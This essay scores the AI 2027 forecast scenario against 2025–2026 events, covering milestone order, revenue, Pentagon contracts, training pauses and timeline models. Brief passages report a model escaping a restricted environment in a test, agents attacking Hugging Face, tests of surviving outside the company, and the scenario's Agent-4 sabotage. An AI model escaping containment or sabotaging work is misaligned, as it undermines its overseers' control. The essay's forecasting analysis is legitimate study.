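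His clearest example is a very close call. The scenario puts the coding test in mid-2025 and Agent-2's hacking about 19 months later, in February 2027. AI passed the coding test just after Mythos, or possibly in the same month if "mid-2025" means May. The order may have reversed, but there isn't enough evidence to tell. The gap did shrink, from about 19 months to three at most.

Even a clear reversal here would barely weaken the scenario's explanation, which doesn't make either ability depend on the other. Finding software flaws is itself a capability, and Mythos could not have created the risk before it had that capability. The case therefore shows that one ability developed faster than the scores used to track another. A real example of a risk preceding its capability would be something like a government responding to an AI that doesn't exist yet.

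Another security milestone is a model that testers judge able to survive outside the company, which means it must be able to keep running on an outside system as well as reach one. FutureSearch judged in April 2026 that Mythos had not got that far. In a test that Anthropic disclosed that month, Mythos got out of a restricted environment after researchers had told it to try, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reports of such incidents can't replace a test of whether a model can survive outside.

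### The Pentagon's contracts and its dispute with Anthropic

In AI 2027, the Department of Defense quietly begins to expand its direct contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026. According to FutureSearch, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. If any direct contract with a leading company counts, the milestone came 14 to 17 months early. FutureSearch places the passage in the early-2026 chapter, but it appears in the late-2026 chapter, so the contract came about twice as early as FutureSearch's dating implies.

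The scenario puts the $500 billion valuation, the $18 billion in revenue and the coding test before the defence contract, but the contract came first, in July 2025, so all three pairs are discordant. The scenario only narrates the events in that order and doesn't present any of the three as a reason for the contract, so a score restricted to causal pairs would ignore these pairs.

A stricter scorer could object that the scenario describes an expansion of contracts and that Anthropic isn't the company used to grade OpenBrain's finances. OpenAI expanded its Pentagon contract in early 2026. That would still be at least five months early, but it came after the valuation and the revenue milestone, so using OpenAI changes two of the three results and leaves only the coding test out of order.

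The dispute came in February 2026. Anthropic had refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies connected to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove its restrictions. A federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked the designation and called it illegal retaliation.

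FutureSearch compares the government's 2026 designation of Anthropic with the scenario's May 2027, when OpenBrain sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety. In both cases, concern about safety starts to look like disloyalty. But in the scenario, the government's security rules remove individuals from a company that cooperates, while in 2026 the government tried to exclude an entire company that didn't. Nobody at Anthropic lost a place on its main project because of the designation. The milestone as worded hasn't happened yet, but it isn't late.

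A looser milestone, such as "the government punishes people or companies for putting safety first", would have a date of February 2026, 15 months earlier than in the scenario. The interval between the contract and the clash would also fit surprisingly well, since the scenario leaves five to eight months and the real gap was seven. The whole sequence would then have shifted about 15 months earlier without stretching. The scenario should get no credit for the order, because a quarrel over the terms of a contract can hardly come before the contract. The interval is a single observation, and it relies on a milestone that the scorer loosened after seeing the news.

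The companies' roles differed too. In the scenario, OpenBrain is the single leading company and has a close relationship with the government. In 2026 the Pentagon could punish Anthropic and turn to OpenAI, which accepted the terms Anthropic had refused. A scenario with only one leading company could not include this kind of conflict. FutureSearch notes that OpenAI's behaviour matches OpenBrain's more closely than Anthropic's does.

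### The pauses of 2026 and the decision of October 2027

AI companies began pausing some of their training more than a year before the date AI 2027 gives for the decision whether to slow down. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. By 25 September, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models.

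The public argument over slowing AI development began at about the same time. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express describes his call as a response to the year's hacking incidents and reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. METR's staff were at Anthropic at the time, studying the company, which was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

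In the scenario, a joint committee of officials and company leaders makes the decision in response to signs of sabotage by Agent-4. But in 2026 the companies acted on their own, without the government as a partner, and for limited periods. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

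If a scorer nevertheless counted September 2026 as the date of the decision, the decision would be 13 months early. In the scenario, five milestones lead to it, directly or indirectly, but only the coding test and the defence contract came before that date. The superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher had not been reached, and the 1.9x research uplift became public only in November. Three of the five causal pairs would therefore be discordant, including the superhuman researcher and the decision. The link between those two is the main subject of the scenario's last chapters before it splits.

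The scenario omitted the pauses, so counting them as an ordering error is too harsh. OpenBrain doesn't pause training for safety reasons before October 2027, and nobody in the story persuades rival companies to support a slowdown a year earlier. A rank measure can't score an omitted event because there is no predicted date to compare. The scorer should keep the joint decision as a milestone that hasn't happened and list the pauses separately as important events that the scenario missed.

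The omission is still relevant to the scenario's explanation. In AI 2027, the most serious argument about slowing down begins after a superhuman researcher exists and a leak reveals what it is doing. In 2026, hacking incidents and the expectation that AI would soon build its own successors were enough to start one. Brinsa writes that Amodei named the acceleration of research as his first concern in September, two months before METR published its estimate. People can react to a capability they expect, so political milestones may come before the technical ones that a scenario gives as their cause.

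## Revenue and adoption that ran ahead of or behind capability

Customers, like politicians, acted before AI had the abilities that AI 2027 forecast. In the scenario, agents score 85% on the coding test in mid-2025, and the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion at the end of that year. By late 2026, revenue reaches $55 billion, companies that have integrated AI assistants well lead a stock market boom, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

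Revenue kept to this schedule in 2025, but the coding score fell behind it. The AI Futures Project puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion at the end of the year, when the best coding score was still 81%. The 2026 results are harder to interpret because they depend on which company the scorer follows and what counts as adoption.

### Revenue in 2026

Anthropic filed for a public share offering on 26 October 2026, so its revenue for the first half of the year comes from a regulatory filing. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), the company left its own annualised figure blank. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its annualised revenue at the end of November comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through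 November* (2026). The table shows quarterly revenue multiplied by four as an annualised figure.

| Company and period | Revenue | Annualised | Confirmed by the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April to June | $11.6B | $46B | Yes, in its filing |
| Anthropic, July to September | about $17B | $68B | Yes |
| OpenAI, July to September | $10B | $40B | No, it declined to comment |
| OpenAI, end of November | | about $50B | No |

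OpenAI is almost exactly on the scenario's path. Growth at a constant percentage rate from $18 billion to $55 billion over 2026 would put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. Revenue for the whole year would be about $33 billion, close to the $35 billion that AI 2027 lists for OpenBrain in its panel of key metrics. Dean's figure for the same year is higher, at $45 billion. OpenAI could still miss $55 billion, because its annualised revenue hadn't grown for two months by the end of November and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections.

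An earlier report put OpenAI well past that level. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. That is hard to reconcile with revenue of $10 billion for the quarter. At $70 billion a year, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving $2.1 billion each for July and August, less than OpenAI earned in an average month of the previous quarter. Mills's sources may have counted contracts that customers had signed but not yet paid for. The lower figure is safer to use for scoring.

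Anthropic reached the milestone early. If its revenue grew steadily between the second and third quarters, it passed an annualised $55 billion around the end of June, six months before the end of the year. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, but a common method would have to cut Anthropic's third-quarter figure by about a fifth to put it below $55 billion.

AI 2027 predicted that AI would pass the coding test about 16 months before the $55 billion revenue milestone. AI passed the test between about May and July 2026, too close to when Anthropic reached $55 billion to tell which came first. If OpenAI's revenue is used instead, the coding test came first, as predicted.

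The scenario has one company in the lead throughout, whereas Anthropic overtook OpenAI after earning only $4.6 billion in all of 2025. A scorer who follows whichever company is ahead is consistent with the term "leading company", but takes the highest revenue figure at each date. When several companies compete closely, this makes revenue milestones look earlier than they would for any single company chosen in advance.

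### Other forecasters also underestimated revenue

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, registered predictions for 2025 on 13 December 2024 and later graded them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high for every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her forecast. She greatly underestimated revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $17 billion in annualised revenue by December 2025, and they reached about $30.5 billion.

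Cotra made these predictions in the AI 2025 survey, in which she came third out of 421 forecasters. The median respondent expected $16 billion, a little over half the actual figure. Epoch AI considers this underestimate the survey's most striking result, since the respondents were probably expecting faster AI progress than almost anyone else.

But the survey's respondents didn't consistently overestimate benchmark scores. Their median forecast was too high on the coding test but very close on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and on a test of machine learning research. It was too low on OSWorld, the test of basic computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and on the hacking test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual). Effects outside the laboratory didn't all exceed expectations either. Respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important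 problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave respondents a combined figure of $4.7 billion for 2024, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August. By the end of the year the total was about $6.4 billion. Cotra had multiplied the starting figure by about 3.8. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $24 billion, so the outdated figure explains about half of her error. It explains less of the median forecast's error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion, and revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

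AI 2027 came out a few months later and did better. It forecast $18 billion in revenue for one company, more than the median respondent had expected for three. Even so, it forecast that AI companies' revenues would triple over 2025, which was also too slow.

Cotra's next forecast looks much closer. Her median for December 2026 is $110 billion in combined revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a 20% chance each of less than $60 billion and more than $300 billion. OpenAI's November rate and Anthropic's third-quarter rate already add up to $118 billion without xAI.

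### What counts as adoption

Revenue can rise quickly while few people or companies pay much. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users.

Large companies have adopted AI widely if spending $100,000 a year on it counts as adoption. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least that much with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. They include over half of the Fortune 500. But $100,000 is a small expense for a company of that size. Only about 250 customers spent $10 million or more, and the five largest provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

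Other common measures could give still different dates. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and a simple share of firms counts a small shop that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a bank that has automated a department. Surveys of profits are a stricter test, because a firm can use AI every day without earning more. In software, the amount of code written would show adoption earlier than the number of products released if the extra code still has to be tested and reviewed.

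AI 2027 says that many companies fit agents into their work in mid-2025 and that people find ways to automate routine parts of their jobs in early 2026, but it sets no threshold for either, such as a share of firms, a number of users or an effect on profits. A scorer can date only two measures of adoption from the text, the leading company's revenue and the market for junior programmers. AI 2027 gives a number for the revenue, but the scorer has to supply one for the job market.

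### The market for junior programmers

Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen, while overall employment in those jobs has hardly changed. Payroll data reported by Fortune (2026) shows that employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to April 2026, but among workers aged 22 to 25 it was shrinking by 3.8% a year. *Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of software developers of that age fell by 20% between late 2022 and September 2025.

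The nearly flat total doesn't count against the scenario, in which AI has both taken and created jobs by late 2026. But the fall among young developers started more than two years before AI 2027 came out, so the scorer should measure it from April 2025. The table shows how much the starting date matters for a 10% threshold. The last two rows assume employment keeps falling at a steady rate.

| Group aged 22 to 25 | Measured from | Falls 10% by |
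|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Late 2022 | Before September 2025 |
| Software developers | April 2025 | About August 2026 |
| All highly exposed jobs | April 2025 | About the end of 2027 |

The jobs milestone is at least a year early in the first row, just ahead of its late-2026 window in the second, and a year late in the third. The scenario's causal account requires the coding test to come first, and the choice of row also affects whether it did. In the first row, the jobs milestone comes before the coding test, so the pair is discordant. In the other two rows, the coding test comes first, though by only about a month in the second.

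Headcount is also an imperfect stand-in for the milestone, which is about job openings. When a company stops hiring, its number of young staff falls only gradually, as they leave or grow older.

It isn't clear how much of the decline AI has caused. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, attributes the rise only partly and tentatively to AI. In late 2022 no AI agent could do a junior programmer's job, so the early part of the decline probably had other causes too. The decline among young workers in exposed jobs steepened after April 2024, as one would expect if AI was contributing more.

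### Why revenue could come before capability

Anthropic's accounts offer only limited support for the idea that companies might pay for AI before they know whether it helps. A company could buy access for all its staff because competitors had done so, then find that little changed. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains, so the payments stop when staff stop using the models. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Disappointed customers would be unlikely to do that. Heavy use still doesn't prove that customers benefit, since an agent can run all day without producing anything valuable, and Anthropic warns that some large customers could cut their spending.

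Low prices may have helped OpenAI's revenue more than Anthropic's. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, and its third-quarter operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Anthropic lost $567 million on $17 billion in revenue. These losses include the cost of developing new models, so they don't show that OpenAI sells its existing models for less than they cost to run. AI 2027 also forecast heavy spending, with OpenBrain paying $40 billion for computing power in 2026.

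A better-supported explanation is that AI becomes useful long before it is reliable. Suppose an agent succeeds at three in four programming tasks that take a person two hours, and checking its work takes ten minutes. Even if the programmer has to start again after every failure, the agent saves an average of 80 minutes per task. So customers can have good reason to pay for an agent that scores 75% on a coding test, and they may care less about a rise to 85% than about a lower price or easier checking.

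The AI Futures Project quotes a statement from September 2025 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was generating over $500 million in annualised revenue and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. The best coding scores were still below 85%. AI 2027 was largely right that many companies would be using agents in mid-2025 despite their unreliability. Its main error was in how soon the test scores would rise.

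Slow change inside firms should have the opposite effect, delaying the consequences of AI until after the capability exists. A company may have to reorganise its work, train staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes before it can do without junior employees. This could explain why overall employment in exposed jobs changed so much more slowly than revenue grew. It can't explain why revenue arrived before the coding score, because slow integration would have delayed revenue too.

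### Does the 65% grade measure real-world ability?

The blog Second Thoughts challenged the AI Futures Project's estimate that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the predicted pace. It argued that the figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are poor direct measures of what AI can do in the real world. It considered the most important part of the forecast to be how much AI speeds up its own development, which the project had graded at only 17%.

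Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the grade was so low mainly because the project had since lowered its estimate of research uplift in early 2025, not because uplift had grown slowly. Lifland also described progress as 17% slower than predicted, but that would be a pace of 0.83, which is better than the overall grade. A pace of 0.17 fits the rest of his explanation.

Lifland also corrected the blog's claim that revenue was at 80% of the prediction, explaining that this figure was the average of the grades for revenue and valuation. Since valuation scored 44%, revenue must have scored about 116%. Kokotajlo considers revenue "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities", so on his view the project had already measured some of what the blog said was missing.

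The blog's author accepted the corrections and edited the post, but still saw a gap between what AI could do and how much it was used. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $60 billion in annualised revenue at the time. The author thought this was remarkably high for such a young technology but remarkably low for AI as capable as its benchmark scores implied. Lifland thought that stories about companies struggling to integrate AI should be given little weight compared with revenue growth.

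Second Thoughts was right that a grade for AI 2027's central claim should depend heavily on research uplift. But the 17% figure was a weak basis for judging it, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic points to much faster progress. The remaining disagreement is about why AI doesn't earn even more. Firms may be slow to use the AI they have, or AI may be less capable in ordinary work than benchmarks suggest.

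One way to distinguish slow adoption from overstated capability would be to track spending on a single model after its release, at a constant price. If firms are slow to adapt, they should keep finding new uses and spend more on the same model. If the model is less capable than its scores suggest, spending should level off until a better one arrives. OpenAI's two months of flat revenue in late 2026 can't distinguish between these explanations, because in October the company released a model at half the price of two others in its range, and lower prices can keep revenue flat even as use grows.

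In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began using revenue and the speed-up in coding, alongside time horizons, to predict when the automated coder would arrive. It was surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. If revenue does track capability closely, counting revenue and capability milestones separately overstates how much independent evidence they provide.

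## AI 2027's two scores, and what a right order is worth

Enough of AI 2027's milestones have happened to give its order and dates a first score. The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published grade, and scores the forecast as of 30 November 2026. It uses the fourteen milestones listed earlier and dates each one by the first company to reach it. It measures delays from the middle of the predicted window, so a negative number means the milestone came early.

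| Milestone | Predicted | Actual | Delay (months) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-used assistants | Mid-2025 | July 2025 | 0 | |
| Coding test | Mid-2025 | May to July 2026 | about 11 | Exact date uncertain |
| $500B valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 | |
| $18B revenue | End of 2025 | About November 2025 | −1 | |
| Good at hacking | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to April 2026 | 0 to 4 | Contested |
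| Direct defence contract | Late 2026 | July 2025 | −15 | Contested |
| Junior software jobs hit | Late 2026 | No stable date | | Contested, left out |
| $55B revenue | Late 2026 | End of June 2026 | −4 | Contested |
| 1.9x research uplift | End of 2026 | November 2026 | −1 | Contested |
| Able to survive outside | January 2027 | | | Censored |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | | | Censored |
| Safety sympathisers sidelined | May to July 2027 | | | Censored |
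| Superhuman AI researcher | August or September 2027 | | | Censored |
| Decision whether to slow down | October 2027 | | | Censored |

Three of the dates are estimates. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, so if it was tripling every year, it passed $18 billion in late November. The best score on the hacking test was 82% at the end of 2025, just below the threshold, and Claude Mythos Preview was clearly good at hacking by April. The date for the research uplift is when METR disclosed it.

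The jobs milestone drops out because its date depends on when the scorer starts measuring, so none of its pairs has a stable order.

### Counting the pairs

The scenario gives an order for 77 pairs of milestones, not counting pairs whose order follows from definitions. Excluding the ten that involve the jobs milestone leaves 67. Both milestones have happened in 20 of these pairs, only one has in 38, and neither has in nine.

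The next table shows the 20 pairs in which both have happened. Each row is the milestone that AI 2027 put first.

| Predicted first | $18B revenue | Good at hacking | Defence contract | $55B revenue | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | right | right | same month | right | right |
| Coding test | wrong | too close | wrong | too close | right |
| $500B valuation | right | right | wrong | right | right |
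| $18B revenue | | unranked | wrong | fixed by definition | right |
| Good at hacking | unranked | | wrong | right | right |

Twelve pairs are concordant, five are discordant, and the scorer can't judge three. The share of judged pairs in the right order is 12/17, or 71%, and tau is (12 − 5) / 17 = 0.41. If the two pairs marked "too close" both turned out wrong, tau would fall to 0.26.

All 38 pairs with one past and one future milestone are concordant, because everything that has happened was due before everything that hasn't. Adding them gives 50 concordant pairs out of 55, or 91%, and a tau of 0.82. The score without them, 12 out of 17, is more informative. Tossing a coin for each of the 17 pairs would get at least 12 right about 7% of the time, and a random order would do so more often because the pairs share milestones.

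Four of the five errors involve the $200 million defence contract, which Anthropic signed more than a year before AI 2027's date for such a contract. Without it, tau for past pairs rises from 0.41 to 0.85.

### The median delay

The eight milestones with dates came a median of half a month early. This makes the forecast look better than it is, because a milestone due in late 2026 or later could be included only if it came early or nearly on time. Among the five milestones whose windows had closed by the day of scoring, the median delay is that of the hacking milestone, between zero and four months.

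When the five censored milestones are included, the median timing of all thirteen depends on when those five arrive. If they all arrived the day after scoring, the median milestone would be a month and a half early. If they took many years, it would be four months late.

Either way, the typical milestone came close to its forecast date, but the eight missed by nearly five months on average and ranged from 15 months early to 11 months late. Because some were early and others late, multiplying every wait by the same factor wouldn't fix the dates.

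### How the scorer's choices change the result

The table repeats the count with different choices. "Past pairs" are those in which both milestones have happened.

| Choice | Past pairs right | Tau | All judged pairs right | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 12 of 17 | 0.41 | 50 of 55 | 0.82 |
| Mythos matches the February 2027 hacker | 12 of 18 | 0.33 | 49 of 56 | 0.75 |
| Firm use replaces revenue, loose threshold | 8 of 11 | 0.45 | 41 of 44 | 0.86 |
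| Firm use replaces revenue, strict threshold | 7 of 11 | 0.27 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI only, for money, contract and uplift | 7 of 9 | 0.56 | 44 of 46 | 0.91 |
| Research uplift not yet reached | 7 of 12 | 0.17 | 45 of 50 | 0.80 |
| Causal pairs only | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |

The main calculation matches Mythos to the late-2025 passage about a good hacker. If the scorer matches it to the February 2027 passage instead, Mythos came before three milestones that the scenario placed ahead of it: the $55 billion in revenue, the research uplift and a model able to survive outside the company. This change barely affects the median delay of the milestones already due.

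AI 2027 sets no threshold for companies' use of agents, so the table uses two. Under the loose threshold, the milestone was met by mid-2025, as predicted, because many companies were using agents by then. Under the strict one, it is met only when half of the Fortune 500 each spend at least $100,000 a year with one AI company, which the calculation places in the year ending in September 2026. That puts this milestone after the defence contract and makes the pair discordant.

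AI 2027's order scores better when every milestone is taken from the same company. OpenAI expanded its Pentagon contract only after its valuation and revenue had passed their thresholds, and it hasn't reached $55 billion. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading post objected that no company is in the lead any more, because different companies are ahead in different areas. If so, taking the first company to reach each milestone produces a sequence that no single company followed.

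The research uplift affects the past pairs most. If METR's estimate is too high, that group loses five correct pairs and tau drops to 0.17. METR could publish little of its evidence, and Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

Little evidence supports the perfect causal score. Nine of its ten pairs compare a past milestone with a future one, and the tenth compares the coding test with the research uplift. Of the three other causal pairs, one involves the jobs milestone and two are still open. Counting the training pauses of 2026 as the decision whether to slow down would cut tau from 1 to 0.5, although the pauses are a poor match for that milestone.

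### The case for giving credit

A forecast that gets the order of milestones right but their speed wrong is still useful, because people can re-date it. The AI Futures Project's grading method is based on this idea. Lifland gave a reason on AXRP to expect an early delay to carry forward. Nobody knows how much ability a given amount of computing power and research will produce, and that uncertainty affects both how long full coding automation will take and how long superintelligence will take after that. If the first takes longer than expected, the second probably will too. Someone who trusts the order can therefore use delays in the earlier steps to update their estimates for the later ones.

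The argument is strongest for milestones with a common cause and has little bearing on a valuation, a Pentagon contract or a vote. Lifland also told AXRP that moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029, or changing the speed of its takeoff, would have meant "a pretty large amount of work", which suggests that a later version would have needed more than new dates.

The project's November 2026 update is a good example of re-dating. In August, Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median was about 2030. Both now expect it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of estimating the date:

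- Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement along a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028.

The first two methods don't assume that AI will speed up progress any further, so their estimates could be too slow, while the staff reports could be too optimistic. None of them changes the order of the milestones, which is coding, then AI research, then Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the group's term for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group gives that last milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

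Knowing the order of events also helps people watch for warning signs and rehearse their responses. The AI Futures Project defends writing a detailed scenario by comparing it to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even if no war follows the script. It has run its own tabletop exercise more than 30 times, with players including AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise opens in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the AI's weights. This practice is useful in whatever year the two events happen, as long as they come close together. If the theft came three years before the coder, the players would have rehearsed the wrong problem.

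Todd's forecasts are another case in which the account of what would drive progress was more accurate than the numbers. In March 2025, Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and software that lets them act as agents. All four have so far, but his figures for the end of 2026 were too low. A reader who relied on them would have prepared for the right kind of AI too late. For safety work this is usually a worse mistake than preparing too early, so a forecast with the right account should get less credit if its dates were too late than if they were too early.

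### Easy orders and rival explanations

AI 2027's correct pairs depend heavily on two milestones whose places in the order were easy to guess. The AI Futures Project mentions Operator, a computer-using assistant that already existed when the scenario came out, so little-used assistants would obviously come first. A near-doubling of research speed would obviously come last. Without those two milestones, four past pairs are right and five are wrong, and tau is −0.11. This test is harsh because it removes only correct pairs, but it shows that the scenario has so far earned little credit for orders that informed readers would have disputed.

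A correct order also doesn't show which explanation is right when several predict it. Suppose AI passes a coding test in 2026, automates coding in 2028 and automates the rest of AI research in 2029. AI that speeds up its own development would produce this sequence, but so would steady growth in computing power without that feedback, as long as each milestone is harder than the one before.

The model behind AI 2027's timelines shows how much the explanations can differ while the order stays the same. In one version, the time horizon doubles after 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

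4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever length it starts from. A computational physicist who worked through the model's code in 2025 made this one of his main objections. AI could start with a horizon of a nanosecond and the curve would still produce a superhuman coder in under four years. Someone who reran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes found that the single most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

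The physicist also objected that the modellers gave the 10% no range of uncertainty, even though it's among the numbers that matter most. He added that a recent speed-up in the data could support many other curves. If he's right, a superhuman coder in 2027 would be weak evidence for this model, and the order of the milestones would be no evidence at all, since every version predicts the same order.

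Lifland read the critique before publication, accepted some of its points and agreed to remove one of the arguments for the curve. According to a May 2025 note in his forecast with Jurkovic, changes made after feedback had lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not greatly". But he kept the curve's general shape. In his AXRP interview, he argues that an AI better than people at every task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. A curve that has to reach infinity must at some point grow faster than an exponential. Such curves had a 45% weight in the original model and have about 90% in the newer one, which also varies how strongly they bend.

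This answers the objection to a curve that reaches infinity, but not the objection to the date when it does. Lifland told AXRP that setting the curve's shape is very hard, and that people disagree wildly about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. He based the shape mainly on his intuitions about how much harder some tasks are than others, which he wrote down before seeing what they implied, and partly on past data. A forecast built this way may well get the order of milestones right, but its dates need a separate test.

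### Did the dates keep moving?

Marcus's complaint that the scenario "has officially been postponed" is stronger than the mix-up between medians and most likely years suggests. People who can move the date each year while keeping the story never have to admit that the story was wrong. This is even easier when the sequence has no deadline. Naam, for example, argues that AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google contradicts forecasts of imminent superintelligence. A defender of the sequence could accept all his figures and reply that the steps will take longer, without conceding that the sequence is wrong.

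The AI Futures Project has two good replies, that it was never confident of AGI in 2027 and that its forecasts have moved in both directions. FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo cited better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. The dates then moved earlier in April 2026, when the project's post opened with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They moved earlier again in August and November.

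A forecaster's median can also move later when they learn nothing except that the event hasn't happened yet. The forecaster from the first section, whose median was 2029, gave an event a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and a 27% chance of happening in the two years after that. If 2027 ends without the event, 75% of the original probability remains, so the chance for those two years becomes 27 / 75, or 36%. That is below 50%, so the median is now later than 2029.

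These replies defend the forecasters against a charge of bad faith, but the scenario's dates still have to be scored as published. The year in the title brought AI 2027 much of its attention, and Kokotajlo has since said that a title he had considered, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, would have been better. Forecasters who benefit from a date should accept being graded on it, even if they would give a different date today.

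### A rule against endless postponement

Forecasters can prevent this dispute by writing two lists on the day they publish. The first gives a deadline for each important milestone, and a milestone that misses its deadline counts as a failure even if it happens later. The second gives the reversals in the order of milestones that would refute the explanation, whatever the dates. Neither list changes afterwards. A revised forecast gets its own lists and score, and the old score remains.

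It's too late to do this for all of AI 2027, but its main claims are still open. The following lists would be reasonable.

| Claim | It fails if |
|---|---|
| A superhuman coder is near | None exists by the end of April 2030 |
| The climb after it is fast | A superhuman AI researcher takes more than 30 months to follow |
| Automated coding leads to research judgement | AI chooses experiments as well as the best researchers while people still write most of the code |
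| A superhuman researcher forces the decision whether to slow down | Government and company make that joint decision before one exists |

The April 2030 deadline is the end of the 80% range that Kokotajlo gave for the automated coder in August 2026, so he saw about a one in ten chance of a later date. Lifland's range ran to October 2070, which is too far away to use as a deadline. The 30 months are five times the six months that AI 2027 leaves between coder and researcher, because its authors thought that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower.

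Deadlines shouldn't come too early either. In its February grading post, the AI Futures Project guessed that even at the end of 2026 nobody could be very confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027, so a missed deadline in December 2026 would have shown little.

The rule also has to specify which excuses count. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. That is fair, because a forecast of what is technically possible shouldn't be scored as wrong when governments decide to prevent it. But after the training pauses of 2026, almost any miss could be blamed on a "substantial" slowdown. The forecasters could say in advance that only a halt of at least three months by all the leading companies counts, and that each deadline is then extended by the length of the halt, not cancelled.

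A forecast with a deadline but no probability is hard to score. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. If May 2027 passes without either, both he and his critics can claim to have been right. That outcome would hurt his score very little if he meant 5% and a lot if he meant 50%.

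The AI Futures Project already offers to bet with people who disagree about a forecast, and pays $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Both offers would help with the rule. To bet, the two sides must agree on a deadline and on what would count. A rival scenario shows which orders of milestones were open to dispute before anyone knew the outcome.

### Decisions that depend on the date

How much a right order is worth also depends on how it will be used. Dates matter more when preparation takes a long time. Suppose a company needs 18 months to protect its models' weights against foreign spies. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027, so the work would have to start by August 2025. If the theft came after twice the predicted wait, in December 2028, the company could start as late as June 2027. Knowing only that the theft comes before the superhuman coder would not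 help the company decide when to start.

A single best date isn't enough for such a decision. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when those events happen. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived in 2027. The company in the example should therefore start early if it can afford to, and choose protections that will still be worth paying for in 2030.

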